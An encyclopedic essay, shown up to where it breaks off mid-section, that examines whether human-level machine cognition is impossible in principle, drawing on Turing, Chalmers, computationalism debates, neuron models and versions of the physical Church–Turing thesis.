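# Is human-level machine cognition impossible in principle?

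## What is claimed, and what "impossible in principle" means

Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a machine could do what a human mind does. Part of the argument is about how soon this could happen, at what cost and with which techniques. A separate question is whether anything in logic, physics or the nature of the mind would stop machines from matching people, however long their builders kept trying.

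A machine has human-level cognition if it is at least as capable as an average human across the range of cognitive tasks. It need not prove new theorems, since most people cannot, but a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else does not qualify. Capability is judged by behaviour, following a precedent the mathematician Alan Turing set in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator uses typed questions to tell a hidden machine from a hidden person. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar stipulation in *The Singularity* (2010). He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Judging by behaviour sets aside, without answering,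 the objection from John Searle and others that a machine could behave like a mind and not be one.

The dispute is older than the electronic computer. In 1840 Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that he designed but never finished. Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French, and Ada Lovelace translated it into English and added long notes (Menabrea and Lovelace, 1843). She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. In 1950 Turing discussed her remark as one of several objections to his own view. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would leave an average interrogator no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. *A Proposal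 for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, planned a two-month study based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". It offered no proof. The conjecture is also stronger than human-level machines require, since Turing had already allowed that engineers might build a working machine by experiment without being able to describe satisfactorily how it operates.

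### Two claims

The positive argument runs:

1. Human cognition is information processing that a physical brain carries out.
2. A computer can match any such processing.
3. Whatever matches that processing has human-level cognition.

Therefore machines can have human-level cognition.

"Can" in the conclusion means possible in principle: neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out, however difficult or expensive it would be. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether the premises are true. Whether cognition is information processing in a brain is largely a question for neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Whether computers can match that processing is a question for mathematics and physics. The step from matching it to human-level cognition is almost trivial if behaviour is the only standard, but hard if understanding or experience is also required.

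The argument does not require computationalism, the view that cognition is a kind of computation. A computer can simulate a storm, although nobody thinks the storm is computing anything. If a computer could simulate a brain in the same way, and the simulation produced the right behaviour, the conclusion would hold even if computationalism were false.

A weaker claim, which people often confuse with the argument above, is that nobody has given a principled reason why humans should stay smarter than machines over centuries. This claim doesn't depend on any view of what brains are, and it could hold even if the premise about computers is false. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If he is right, a digital computer might never match the brain, but Chalmers points out that an artificial system need not be a digital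 computer, and that engineers might build a device that uses the same quantum processes.

The burden of proof differs between the two claims. Anyone who asserts the positive conclusion must prove possibility, either with three premises that all hold up or with a working machine. A critic who casts serious doubt on one premise leaves the conclusion unproved, but does not show it to be false. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) predicts that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, the demonstration will probably come before any formal proof that such a system is possible.

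A critic can refute the weaker claim by establishing a single barrier, and the claim stands until someone does. The barrier must hold for centuries and limit machines more than people, since a limit that stops both at the same point leaves neither ahead. Chalmers mentions a possible objection that fails the second requirement, which is that humans sit at a "limit point in intelligence space" and are already as intelligent as any system could be. He thinks the idea has little initial plausibility. Even if it were true, machines could still tie with people, so humans would have no lasting lead.

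### Logical, physical and practical impossibility

Squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using an unmarked ruler and a compass in finitely many steps, is logically impossible. If the circle has radius 1, the square needs sides of length √π. Ruler and compass can produce only lengths obtained from 1 by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. If √π were such a length, π would be a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it is not. New physics or a more skilled draughtsman would not change this result. The circle can be squared only if the task is changed, for instance by allowing a marked ruler and a curve drawn in advance.

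The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* defines physical possibility as logical consistency with the physical laws, and gives as an example a train travelling at 150 miles an hour. Travel faster than light involves no logical contradiction, but it conflicts with relativity, under which accelerating an object with mass even to the speed of light would take unlimited energy. A claim that something is physically impossible is only as secure as the laws it relies on, so an argument that physics rules out human-level machines would have to identify the law they would break.

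A task is practically impossible if logic and physics both allow it but it needs knowledge, time or resources that nobody could ever have. Listing every possible chess game is an example. The list is finite if the rules force a draw after long stretches without progress, but Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 games of typical length. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were replaced by a computer that listed a trillion games a second, the job would still take more than ten billion times the present age of the universe.

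If building a human-level machine were like listing all possible chess games, the positive conclusion would still be true, because such a machine would be possible in principle. But the weaker claim would be false, because people would stay ahead forever for a principled reason. So only defenders of the weaker claim have to answer the objection that building such a machine would take too many resources.

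Squaring the circle also shows how little the weaker claim asserts. In 1881 nobody had proved the construction impossible, although it was. The lack of a known barrier is some evidence that none exists, and this evidence is stronger when people have looked hard and competently for one.

"Impossible with today's methods" belongs to none of these categories. People do ordinarily use "impossible" for technological limits, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* lists such limits alongside practical obstacles among the things that make a "cannot" true. But a statement about today's methods can be true one year and false the next without any change in logic, in the laws of nature or in the resources that people could ever have. In 1950 Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in his game, and said he was not asking about the computers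 then available. He thought people go wrong by generalizing from the thousands of machines they have seen. They find each one ugly, built for a narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and conclude that all machines must be like that. Turing attributed many of those defects to small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare.

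The same mistake is easy to make with current systems, and Guerzhoy's classification helps to catch it. He sorts sceptical arguments about autoregressive language models, which generate text piece by piece, into five claims about human-level language: that no computer can produce it, that computing it would take too many steps, that such a model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data, that such a model could not represent it, and that it is not a computational process. A surprisingly large number of the arguments concern learning from data. Even if proved, a claim of that kind would apply only to one family of machines and one way of making them. Guerzhoy also distinguishes "cannot", which needs a proof, from "may not be able to", which expresses a conjecture or an intuition. Some objections that sound like complaints about present technology would, if correct, establish a fundamental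 limit that nobody has yet shown to exist. They should be judged as arguments about principle, which carry a heavier burden of proof.

### Turing machines, universality and tractability

The premise that a computer can match the brain's processing rests on mathematics that predates electronic computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* informally defines a task as computable if one can specify a sequence of instructions that completes it when some machine carries them out. This definition doesn't specify what the machine can do. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, did so by describing an idealised device. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares, and scans one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine its next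 step, in which it may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state.

Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately without end. It needs four states, and starts in state A on a blank tape:

| State | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | prints 0, moves one square right | B |
| B | moves one square right | C |
| C | prints 1, moves one square right | D |
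| D | moves one square right | A |

The blank squares between the digits leave room for rough notes, which harder calculations need. Something is computable if some table of this kind can work it out, given enough time and tape. Not everything is computable. In the same paper, Turing showed that no general procedure can determine from a machine's description whether that machine will keep printing digits forever.

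A table is only a list of symbols, so a tape can hold it. Turing encoded the four rows above as a single 47-digit number whose first ten digits, 3133253117, stand for the first row. He then described one fixed machine that reads the coded table of any other machine and prints the sequence that machine would print. This property, called universality, is why a single computer can run both a payroll program and a chess program. In 1950 Turing concluded that any digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can mimic any "discrete-state machine", meaning one that jumps between definite, separate states. His example was a wheel that clicks round through three positions and lights a lamp in one of them.

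Turing used universality to answer Lovelace. If some discrete-state machine could learn or "think for itself", then Babbage's engine, which was universal, could have been programmed to mimic it, given adequate storage and speed. Turing thought that Lovelace's evidence gave her good reason to doubt that the engine could originate anything, but that she had not shown it could not.

Universality covers only machines that follow a finite table of rules. Turing conceded that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, and added that, strictly speaking, nothing is, because everything really moves continuously. Universality means that a computer can run any such table, but concluding that a computer can match any brain requires a further claim about physical systems.

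Computability also does not depend on how long a calculation takes. A problem is tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³ (polynomial growth). The machine above solves a tractable problem: it makes two moves per digit, so n digits take 2n moves. By contrast, if a lock opens only to one secret string of n zeros and ones and gives no hint when a guess is wrong, trying every string takes up to 2^n attempts, about a million for 20 digits. For 100 digits, at a billion attempts a second, it takes some 40 trillion years. In 1955, McCarthy and colleagues observed that trying all possible answers in order is an inefficient way to solve a problem, and asked for a theory that would measure how complex a calculation is. Showing that a problem is intractable requires showing that no fast method exists, because even if every known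 method is slow, someone may find a faster one.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers gave the modern debate much of its vocabulary. His paper defines AI as artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), complained after hearing Chalmers speak that he refused to define any of these terms. Although the paper does define them, the complaint has some force against its use of the word "intelligence". Chalmers admits that his definitions assume a measure that can rank any two systems, and he restates the argument in terms of specific capacities, such as programming ability, for readers who doubt that such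 a measure exists.

Chalmers's opening premise is that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". This forecast is much stronger than a claim that AI is possible, but the two qualifications soften it. "Before long" means within centuries, which Chalmers thought conservative compared with the decades many enthusiasts predicted. In 2010 he estimated that human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more likely than not, and said he would be surprised if it arrived within thirty years.

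A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might destroy the necessary technology, or people might decide that such machines were a bad idea and ban the research. He does not count everything that stops AI as a defeater, because that would make the premise almost a tautology. A five-hundred-year ban would keep people ahead of machines for that long, but it would not affect the weaker claim, because it would reveal no limit on what machines can do. A shortage of resources is harder to classify. Chalmers concedes that one might treat it as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there. Only in the second case would it amount to practical impossibility.

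Chalmers supports the forecast partly by arguing that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, that is, simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He lists three ways to resist, which correspond closely to the three premises of the positive argument. The first is to deny that the brain is a machine, by which he means a complex system of law-governed parts interacting in law-governed ways. J. R. Lucas took this position, appealing to Gödel's theorem to argue that people surpass any machine. The second is to grant that the brain is a machine but deny that anyone will ever be able to emulate it. Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus denied that a computational machine could emulate human thought. The third is to grant the emulation but deny that the result would be intelligent. Searle held that even a perfect emulation might have no mind.

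Chalmers thinks that all of these objections fail. He thinks the most important remaining resistance comes from a strong form of dualism, which holds that something nonphysical helps to drive the brain's behaviour and cannot be emulated or artificially created. He sees little evidence for this view, but he does not call the matter entirely settled because so much about the brain and consciousness is still unknown.

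## Is the brain an information processor?

The first premise of the positive argument is that human cognition is information processing that a physical brain carries out. Dualists deny that a physical brain carries out cognition. The term "information processing" is a separate problem because it has several meanings, and the premise can be obvious, doubtful or empty depending on which one is meant. Piccinini and Scarantino (2010), in *Computation vs. information processing*, trace the confusion to the cyberneticians, who studied control in animals and machines and blended Claude Shannon's theory of communication with Turing's theory of computation. Many psychologists and neuroscientists later used "information processing" and "computation" as synonyms. Piccinini and Scarantino distinguish Shannon's statistical measure, information that is about something, and computation.

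### Three meanings

Shannon published his theory in 1948 to help engineers reproduce a message at the far end of a noisy channel. His measure depends only on how probable the message is. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. If one outcome has a probability of 0.9999 and the other 0.0001, the common outcome carries about 0.00014 bits and the rare one about 13.3. Meaning doesn't affect the measure, so the nonsense string "2#r %h@" carries more Shannon information than "avocado" if it is less likely to occur.

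Neuroscientists often measure how much a cell's activity reduces uncertainty about a stimulus. Suppose a light comes on in half of all trials, and a cell fires in 90 per cent of the trials with the light and 10 per cent of those without it. Seeing whether the cell fired then gives an experimenter about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to know whether the light came on. Brains clearly contain information in this sense, but so does anything whose states vary with something else, such as a thermometer. Shannon warned people in other fields that he had aimed his results in a very specific direction.

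Information about something comes in two kinds. Smoke carries natural information about fire because a physical connection links them. The word "smoke" stands for smoke by convention, and people can use it even when there is no smoke. Piccinini and Scarantino call this second kind non-natural information, and others often call it representation. Unlike natural information, it can be false. Brains carry plenty of natural information, since neuroscientists routinely find lawful correlations between neural events and events in the environment. It is also common sense that people's words and concepts represent things, and many psychological theories presuppose it. There is still dispute over how a brain state comes to stand for anything.

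Computation is a separate concept from information processing. In digital computation, a system manipulates strings of digits according to a general rule, where a digit is any state the system can reliably tell apart from the others. Piccinini and Scarantino also define a much broader notion, generic computation, which is any process whose function is to manipulate "medium-independent" vehicles by a rule. Vehicles are medium-independent when only their differences along some dimension matter, not the material they are made of. Sorting words into alphabetical order is the same computation whether the letters are ink marks or voltages. Neurons communicate mainly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and current evidence suggests that chiefly the frequency of spikes matters. If so, brains perform generic computation. Piccinini and Scarantino call this conclusion trivial because they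 made the definition broad enough to guarantee it. They leave open whether brains perform digital computation, and one of them thinks brains probably don't.

Processing information does not imply digital computation, or the reverse. A computer that alphabetizes meaningless words is performing digital computation on symbols that represent nothing. A converter that turns digits into a smoothly varying voltage processes information without performing digital computation. So the premise that the brain is an information processor is true on Shannon's measure and for natural information, very plausible for representation, and unproven for digital computation, which is the only kind of computation that Turing's universality result covers.

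### From one model neuron to three

The idea that brains are digital computers dates from *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron either fires or stays silent, and it fires only if enough of its inputs are active at nearly the same time. They assumed that the only delay that matters occurs at synapses, the junctions between neurons, and that the network's structure never changes.

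In modern notation an active input counts as 1 and a silent one as 0. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches its threshold. With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, it fires only if both inputs are active, so it computes "and". If the threshold is 1, it computes "or".

A single such neuron cannot compute exclusive-or, whatever its weights, because it would have to fire only when exactly one of two inputs is active. It must not fire when both inputs are inactive, so its threshold must be above zero. It must fire for either input alone, so each weight must be at least as large as the threshold. The two weights together then exceed the threshold, so the neuron also fires when both inputs are active, which it should not do.

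Three neurons can do it. Call the inputs x and y:

| Neuron | Inputs and weights | Threshold | Fires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x (+1), y (−1) | 1 | x is active and y is silent |
| B | x (−1), y (+1) | 1 | y is active and x is silent |
| C | A (+1), B (+1) | 1 | A or B fires |

If only x is active, the total is 1 at A and −1 at B, so A fires and then C fires. If only y is active, B fires and then C fires. If both are active, the totals at A and B are 0, so none of the three neurons fires. C's output comes two synaptic delays after the inputs, which is a little over a millisecond by McCulloch and Pitts's figures.

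McCulloch and Pitts proved that logical formulas can describe any network without loops, and that a network exists for any formula of a suitable kind. One of their examples was an illusion in which a cold object can feel hot if it touches the skin only briefly, but feels cold if contact lasts longer. They wrote down when neurons for "hot" and "cold" should fire, given the recent activity of the skin's receptors, and designed a small network that meets those conditions.

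McCulloch and Pitts's result encouraged people to think they already understood the basic computational structure of nervous systems. Piccinini calls that confidence unwarranted in his Brains Blog post *The Computational Theory of Cognition*. McCulloch and Pitts were more careful than some of their readers. They knew that a neuron's threshold shifts with its recent activity and that learning alters the network permanently. They showed that a changing network could be replaced by an equivalent fictitious one with fixed thresholds and connections, but said they did not regard this equivalence as a factual explanation.

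Real neurons also do much more than add and compare. Their inputs arrive on dendrites, branching fibres that process signals before passing them to the cell body. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud et al., 2025) reviews models of one class of large cells in the human cortex. In the models, a single cell's dendrites can produce about 25 separate local spikes at once, compared with about 14 in the equivalent rat cell. Artificial networks of a given depth also copy the human cell's behaviour less accurately than the rat cell's, which suggests the human cell does something more complicated.

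One such cell may even be able to compute exclusive-or. Albert Gidon and colleagues found that some human dendrites respond to moderate input but respond less as the input gets stronger. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) simulated a neuron with this property on an ordinary digital computer. The neuron fired when either of two groups of inputs was active, but the two together held the dendrite at a high voltage that prevented further spikes. The effect disappeared when all the inputs in a group arrived at the same instant. The study used a model and made no new recordings, so it does not show how often this happens in living brains, but it does show that the threshold neuron is a poor guide to what one cell can do.

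### Does a wall run programs?

A quite different objection is that the brain does compute, but so does everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates this with a rock that warms in the morning sun, its temperature passing through T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, can produce 0, 1, 0, 1 if its output is fed back into it. If we label the rock's first and third temperatures "0" and the other two "1", the rock's states match the gate's one for one.

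If a match of this kind is enough for computing, computation is everywhere. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a finite number of states). John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If they are right, the brain does run a program, but this doesn't distinguish it from a wall.

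Chalmers and others reply that a matching history is not enough. A system that implements a program must also be one that would have gone through the right states if it had started differently. The rock fails this test because the sun, not the rock's own state, drives the change. If someone brought it to temperature T in the evening, it would cool down. Chalmers adds that each separate component in the program's description must correspond to a separate part of the object. To implement the three-neuron network above, a wall would need distinct regions for x, y, A, B and C that interacted correctly for all four combinations of inputs. Choosing labels to fit what the wall happened to do in one minute gives no reason to expect that.

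This reply defeats the claim that everything runs every program, but not the milder claim that everything computes something, since even a rock has some reliable causal structure that a simple program describes. On Piccinini's stricter, mechanistic account, a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule, so a calculator computes and a rock doesn't. Brains qualify if one of their functions is to control behaviour by means of spikes, as one function of hearts is to pump blood. The account therefore relies on facts about function, and Searle denied that such facts exist independently of an observer's interests.

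If Searle was right about that as well, computationalism would be in difficulty, because whether the brain computes would depend on who was describing it. But relabelling the states of Searle's wall would not let anyone type a letter on it. A machine's behaviour does not depend on how anyone labels its states, and behaviour is the standard for human-level cognition here. The triviality objection, even if correct, therefore does not limit what machines can be made to do.

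### Governors, codes and spikes

Other critics think the claim that the brain computes is definite but false. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that cognition may work less like a computer than like James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running at a steady speed. A computer could do that job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the steam valve. Watt's governor doesn't go through these steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the valve a little. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

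Van Gelder described the arms with a differential equation. If θ is their angle from the vertical, then

θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where θ′ and θ″ are the angle's rate of change and acceleration, ω is the engine's speed, n the gearing, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r friction. Arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees if the spindle makes one turn a second, and at about 70 degrees if it makes 1.2. Angle and speed influence each other continuously. Van Gelder held that the arm's angle does not represent the speed in any useful sense, and that the governor therefore does not compute.

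Piccinini and Scarantino answer that this conclusion doesn't follow, because computation does not require representation, as the alphabetized nonsense words show. Van Gelder could argue instead that the governor works through weight and rotation, so it doesn't manipulate medium-independent vehicles and, on the mechanistic account, does not compute. That would be a good argument about governors. To extend it to brains, he would need evidence that neural activity similarly depends on its particular material, and the evidence about spike rates suggests the opposite.

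The neuroscientist Romain Brette criticizes the idea that neurons encode information. Researchers have long debated whether the brain's code lies in the rate of spikes or in their exact timing. In *Philosophy of the Spike*, Brette (2015) objects that this debate takes the viewpoint of an outside observer who checks which quantity varies with the stimulus, when the relevant question is which one has a causal role in neural activity. In the example of the cell and the light, the experimenter gains 0.53 bits from the cell even if no other part of the brain responds to it. Brette later extended the criticism to the neural coding metaphor as a whole.

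One way to meet the objection is to include causation in the definition of a neural code. *Time Is of the Essence* counts a pattern of activity as a code only if the rest of the nervous system uses it to achieve some function. This answers Brette's complaint in principle, but it makes codes much harder to find. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* describes the coding problem as still unsolved for most of the brain's subsystems. Brette's criticism therefore weakens much of the evidence for information processing in brains, especially evidence that consists only of correlations.

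Piccinini does think that brains compute, though not in the way McCulloch and Pitts supposed. *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), which he wrote with the biophysicist Sonya Bahar, argues that neural computation is neither digital nor analogue but a distinct kind that needs its own mathematics. Analogue computation needs continuous signals, whereas a train of spikes consists of separate events. Spike trains are also graded, as continuous signals are, so they are not the strings of digits that digital computation needs. A spike and its absence could serve as 1 and 0 if the brain divided time into fixed slots, as a computer's clock does, but all-or-none firing alone does not create those slots.

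### Matching a brain without computing like one

Even if van Gelder was right about brains as well as governors, an engineer can still write a program that takes the arms' present angle and speed, uses the equation to calculate what they will be a thousandth of a second later, and repeats from there. If a sensor supplies the engine's speed and a motor sets the valve to match the calculated angle, the program can do the governor's job. Many modern engines have electronic governors, which use calculation to keep the speed steady, as Watt's governor did without calculating.

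The same holds for brains, so the argument for human-level machines doesn't depend on computationalism. Even if brains are not computers, computers might still match them. To rule that out, a critic would have to find something in the brain's activity that matters to behaviour and that no program can reproduce even approximately. Van Gelder's equation is not an example, since a program can solve it to whatever accuracy the valve requires. Trains of spikes are not an obvious example either, since programs already simulate the cells that produce them.

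Without computationalism, the argument needs a stronger premise about what computers can do. If the brain performed digital computation, Turing's universality result would be enough to show that a universal computer could perform the same computation. If the brain performs some other kind of computation, a digital computer has to approximate it. Piccinini and Scarantino, in *Computation and information*, point out that digital computers can approximate analogue computations by encoding the continuous inputs as strings of digits. If we know only that the brain is a physical system, the argument needs a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a universal computer can simulate whatever a physical system can do. The approximation need not be perfect. No brain responds in exactly the same way twice, and a machine that differed from a particular person no more than that person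 varies from day to day would lose no ability that matters.

People also confuse the question of whether consciousness is computational with the question of whether a digital machine could be conscious. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that someone can deny that computational organization determines consciousness and still accept that a digital machine could be conscious. Someone else can hold that consciousness is computational but deny it to digital machines because they think the computation has to be analogue. This second position is much harder to defend for cognition judged by behaviour, because an approximation that produces the right outputs is enough.

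A critic might answer that simulating some processes does not reproduce them, and that thinking may be one of these. Piccinini and Scarantino give the production of light as an example of a process that depends on its medium. There are many ways to make light, but each has to produce light, and a simulated lamp produces none. The comparison fails for behaviour, because the brain moves a hand by sending signals down nerves, and any device that sent the same signals would move the hand in the same way. A computer's results can drive muscles, motors or a screen, just as the program drove the steam valve. Searle's Chinese room raises the question of whether understanding is more like light than like moving a hand, and that question concerns what a machine would have besides its behaviour.

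The opposite confusion is to conclude that the brain must be a computer because a computer can simulate it. A computer can also simulate a storm, which computes nothing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about rocks, rivers and planetary systems. Computationalism is the claim that the brain's own computations causally explain its behaviour, so supporting it takes evidence about the brain's own parts. McCulloch and Pitts had such evidence in the all-or-none spike, even if they drew too much from it, and Piccinini and Bahar use the same sort of evidence to reject the digital view. A successful emulation would show that a computer can match the emulated brain, but not whether that brain had been computing.

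## Can a computer reproduce whatever a physical system does?

Nobody has shown that the brain is a digital computer, so the premise that computers can match it depends on whether a computer can simulate any physical system, or at least any system like a brain. The Church–Turing thesis does not address this question, though people often cite it as if logicians had proved in the 1930s that such simulation is possible.

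### Clerks, planets and brains

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church wanted to define exactly what such a person can work out by following a finite list of clear instructions. Their thesis is that a Turing machine can work out the same things. The evidence for it is very good. Several quite different definitions of calculation by rule turned out to cover the same functions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says nobody knows of a counterexample.

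This thesis alone implies nothing about brains. When a clerk multiplies two numbers by following rules, a Turing machine can copy her steps. But the thesis doesn't cover the movement of ions across the membranes of her neurons, because that isn't a step in the rules she follows. Extending the thesis to her brain requires a further claim about nature, that a Turing machine can calculate the consequences of the laws brain tissue obeys. Turing did not take that claim for granted. *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) reports that in a 1951 BBC radio lecture he suggested a computer might be unable to simulate the brain because of the brain's quantum-mechanical nature.

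The claim about nature, the physical Church–Turing thesis, has several versions. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, distinguished a modest version from a bold one, and Copeland and colleagues added a third that they call super-bold:

| Version | Claim | Applied to the planets |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | No physical computing system can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot | Nothing follows, unless orbiting is a way of computing |
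| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | A Turing machine can calculate where Mars will be on a given date, to the nearest metre if we like |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour | A Turing machine can determine whether the planets will stay within some fixed distance of one another for ever |

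The positive argument requires the bold thesis to be true, but only of brains, for a limited time and to a limited accuracy. The modest thesis would be enough for someone who already accepts, as Piccinini does, that whatever matters in the brain is computation.

The argument doesn't need the super-bold thesis, which is the most doubtful of the three. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can take a description of how the particles in a material interact and always determine whether there is a gap between the material's lowest energy level and the next. Their proof uses highly artificial materials, and they did not know whether it extends to more natural ones. Even if it does, an emulation of a person only has to produce what she might say over a limited period, such as the next minute or the next fifty years, not determine whether she would ever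 say a particular word in an unlimited future.

### Gandy's discrete machines

Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, tried in 1980 to extend Turing's analysis from clerks to machines. Unlike a clerk, who writes one symbol at a time, a machine may change any number of its parts at once. Gandy considered mechanical assemblies that move in separate, fully determined steps. Assuming that parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light, he proved that a Turing machine can calculate whatever such an assembly can.

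The most important principle in Gandy's proof is that causes act locally. Suppose each step takes a billionth of a second. Light travels about 30 centimetres in that time, so only parts within that distance can affect what a given part does next. Because parts have a minimum size, only a limited number fit into that space, and he also required that they come in a limited number of types. So there are finitely many possible neighbourhoods, and a finite table can list what happens in each. John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, is a simple case. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, so a table with 2^9 = 512 rows gives the next state of every cell on a grid of any size.

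Gandy said that his argument did not apply to "essentially analogue" systems, so his theorem doesn't cover the brain unless the graded and continuous parts of its activity make no difference to what it does. Copeland and colleagues also found that he had assumed, without saying so, that each state of a machine follows from the state immediately before it. A machine that completed infinitely many steps in an hour would break this assumption, because no step would come immediately before its state at the end of the hour. One proposed way of computing something that no Turing machine can relies on such a machine.

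### Deutsch's principle

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed as a principle of physics that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite system that could really exist, not just discrete machines. "Perfectly" means that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could tell the programmed computer from the original.

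If classical physics is true, a Turing machine cannot perfectly reproduce every physical system. A pendulum can start at any angle in a continuous range, and that range contains more values than there are finite strings of symbols, so the machine cannot record every starting angle exactly. Deutsch described a quantum computer whose states vary continuously, and argued that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite number of independent quantum states. A Turing machine could still compute every function on whole numbers that this quantum computer could.

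Deutsch insisted that his principle is empirical. A device that computes what no Turing machine can is logically possible, and there is no reason in advance to expect physical laws to stay within the limits of algorithms. He argued that calculators can add only because the laws of physics happen to allow it. He compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which no single experiment could refute directly but which would be refuted if a well-tested theory contradicted it.

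In 2012 Deutsch applied the principle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a program with all the cognitive abilities characteristic of people. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argued that AGI must be possible. The laws of physics require everything a brain does. Given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate whatever those laws require in arbitrarily fine detail, so some program can do what a brain does. Searle had objected that the computer is only the latest metaphor for the mind, after steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replied that universality follows from the known laws of physics and so is not a metaphor. He did not think AGI was therefore imminent, and complained in the essay that the field had made no progress in sixty years.

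The conclusion follows from the principle, but the principle is less secure than the essay makes it sound. In 1985 Deutsch wrote that physicists could not settle whether nature satisfies it until they better understood the universe's states and dynamics. The question was still open thirty years later. Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) restates the principle in terms of approximate but efficient simulation, and notes that no one has deduced this version from the laws of physics. One reason is that physicists still cannot combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, so they do not know whether a computer could simulate the evaporation of a black hole. Copeland and colleagues conclude that the bold thesis is an open empirical hypothesis, and they know of no evidence against it.

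The case is better for brains than that verdict suggests. Physicists are ignorant mainly about extreme conditions, and conditions in a brain are not extreme. Brains run on chemistry, and physicists have tested its underlying laws very thoroughly. An undiscovered law might still matter there, but anyone who thinks so should be able to point to something neurons do that the known laws get wrong. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith attack Deutsch's principle on a different question, which is whether anyone could write down and solve the equations for something as complicated as a person.

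### Could a brain outdo a Turing machine?

Several authors have described physical processes that no Turing machine could reproduce. Such a process would give people a lasting advantage over machines only if brains could use it and machines could not.

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a candidate in 1981 in a very familiar piece of physics, the equation for waves that spread in three dimensions. They proved that a wave can start from a shape that a Turing machine can calculate to any accuracy, and then develop into one that no Turing machine can calculate. This can happen because waves focus. Suppose the starting height f depends only on the distance from a central point, the wave starts from rest, and it travels one unit of distance per unit of time. After time t, the height at the centre is

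u = f(t) + t f′(t)

where f′ is the slope of the starting shape. Calculating u therefore takes the slope as well as the height, and a function can be computable even though its slope isn't. A ripple that is a billionth of a unit high and a billionth of a unit wide has a slope of about 1, so someone who knows the heights to within a millionth cannot tell whether the ripple is there. A starting shape can contain endlessly many ripples, each finer than the last, arranged so that calculating the slope at a single point would solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve.

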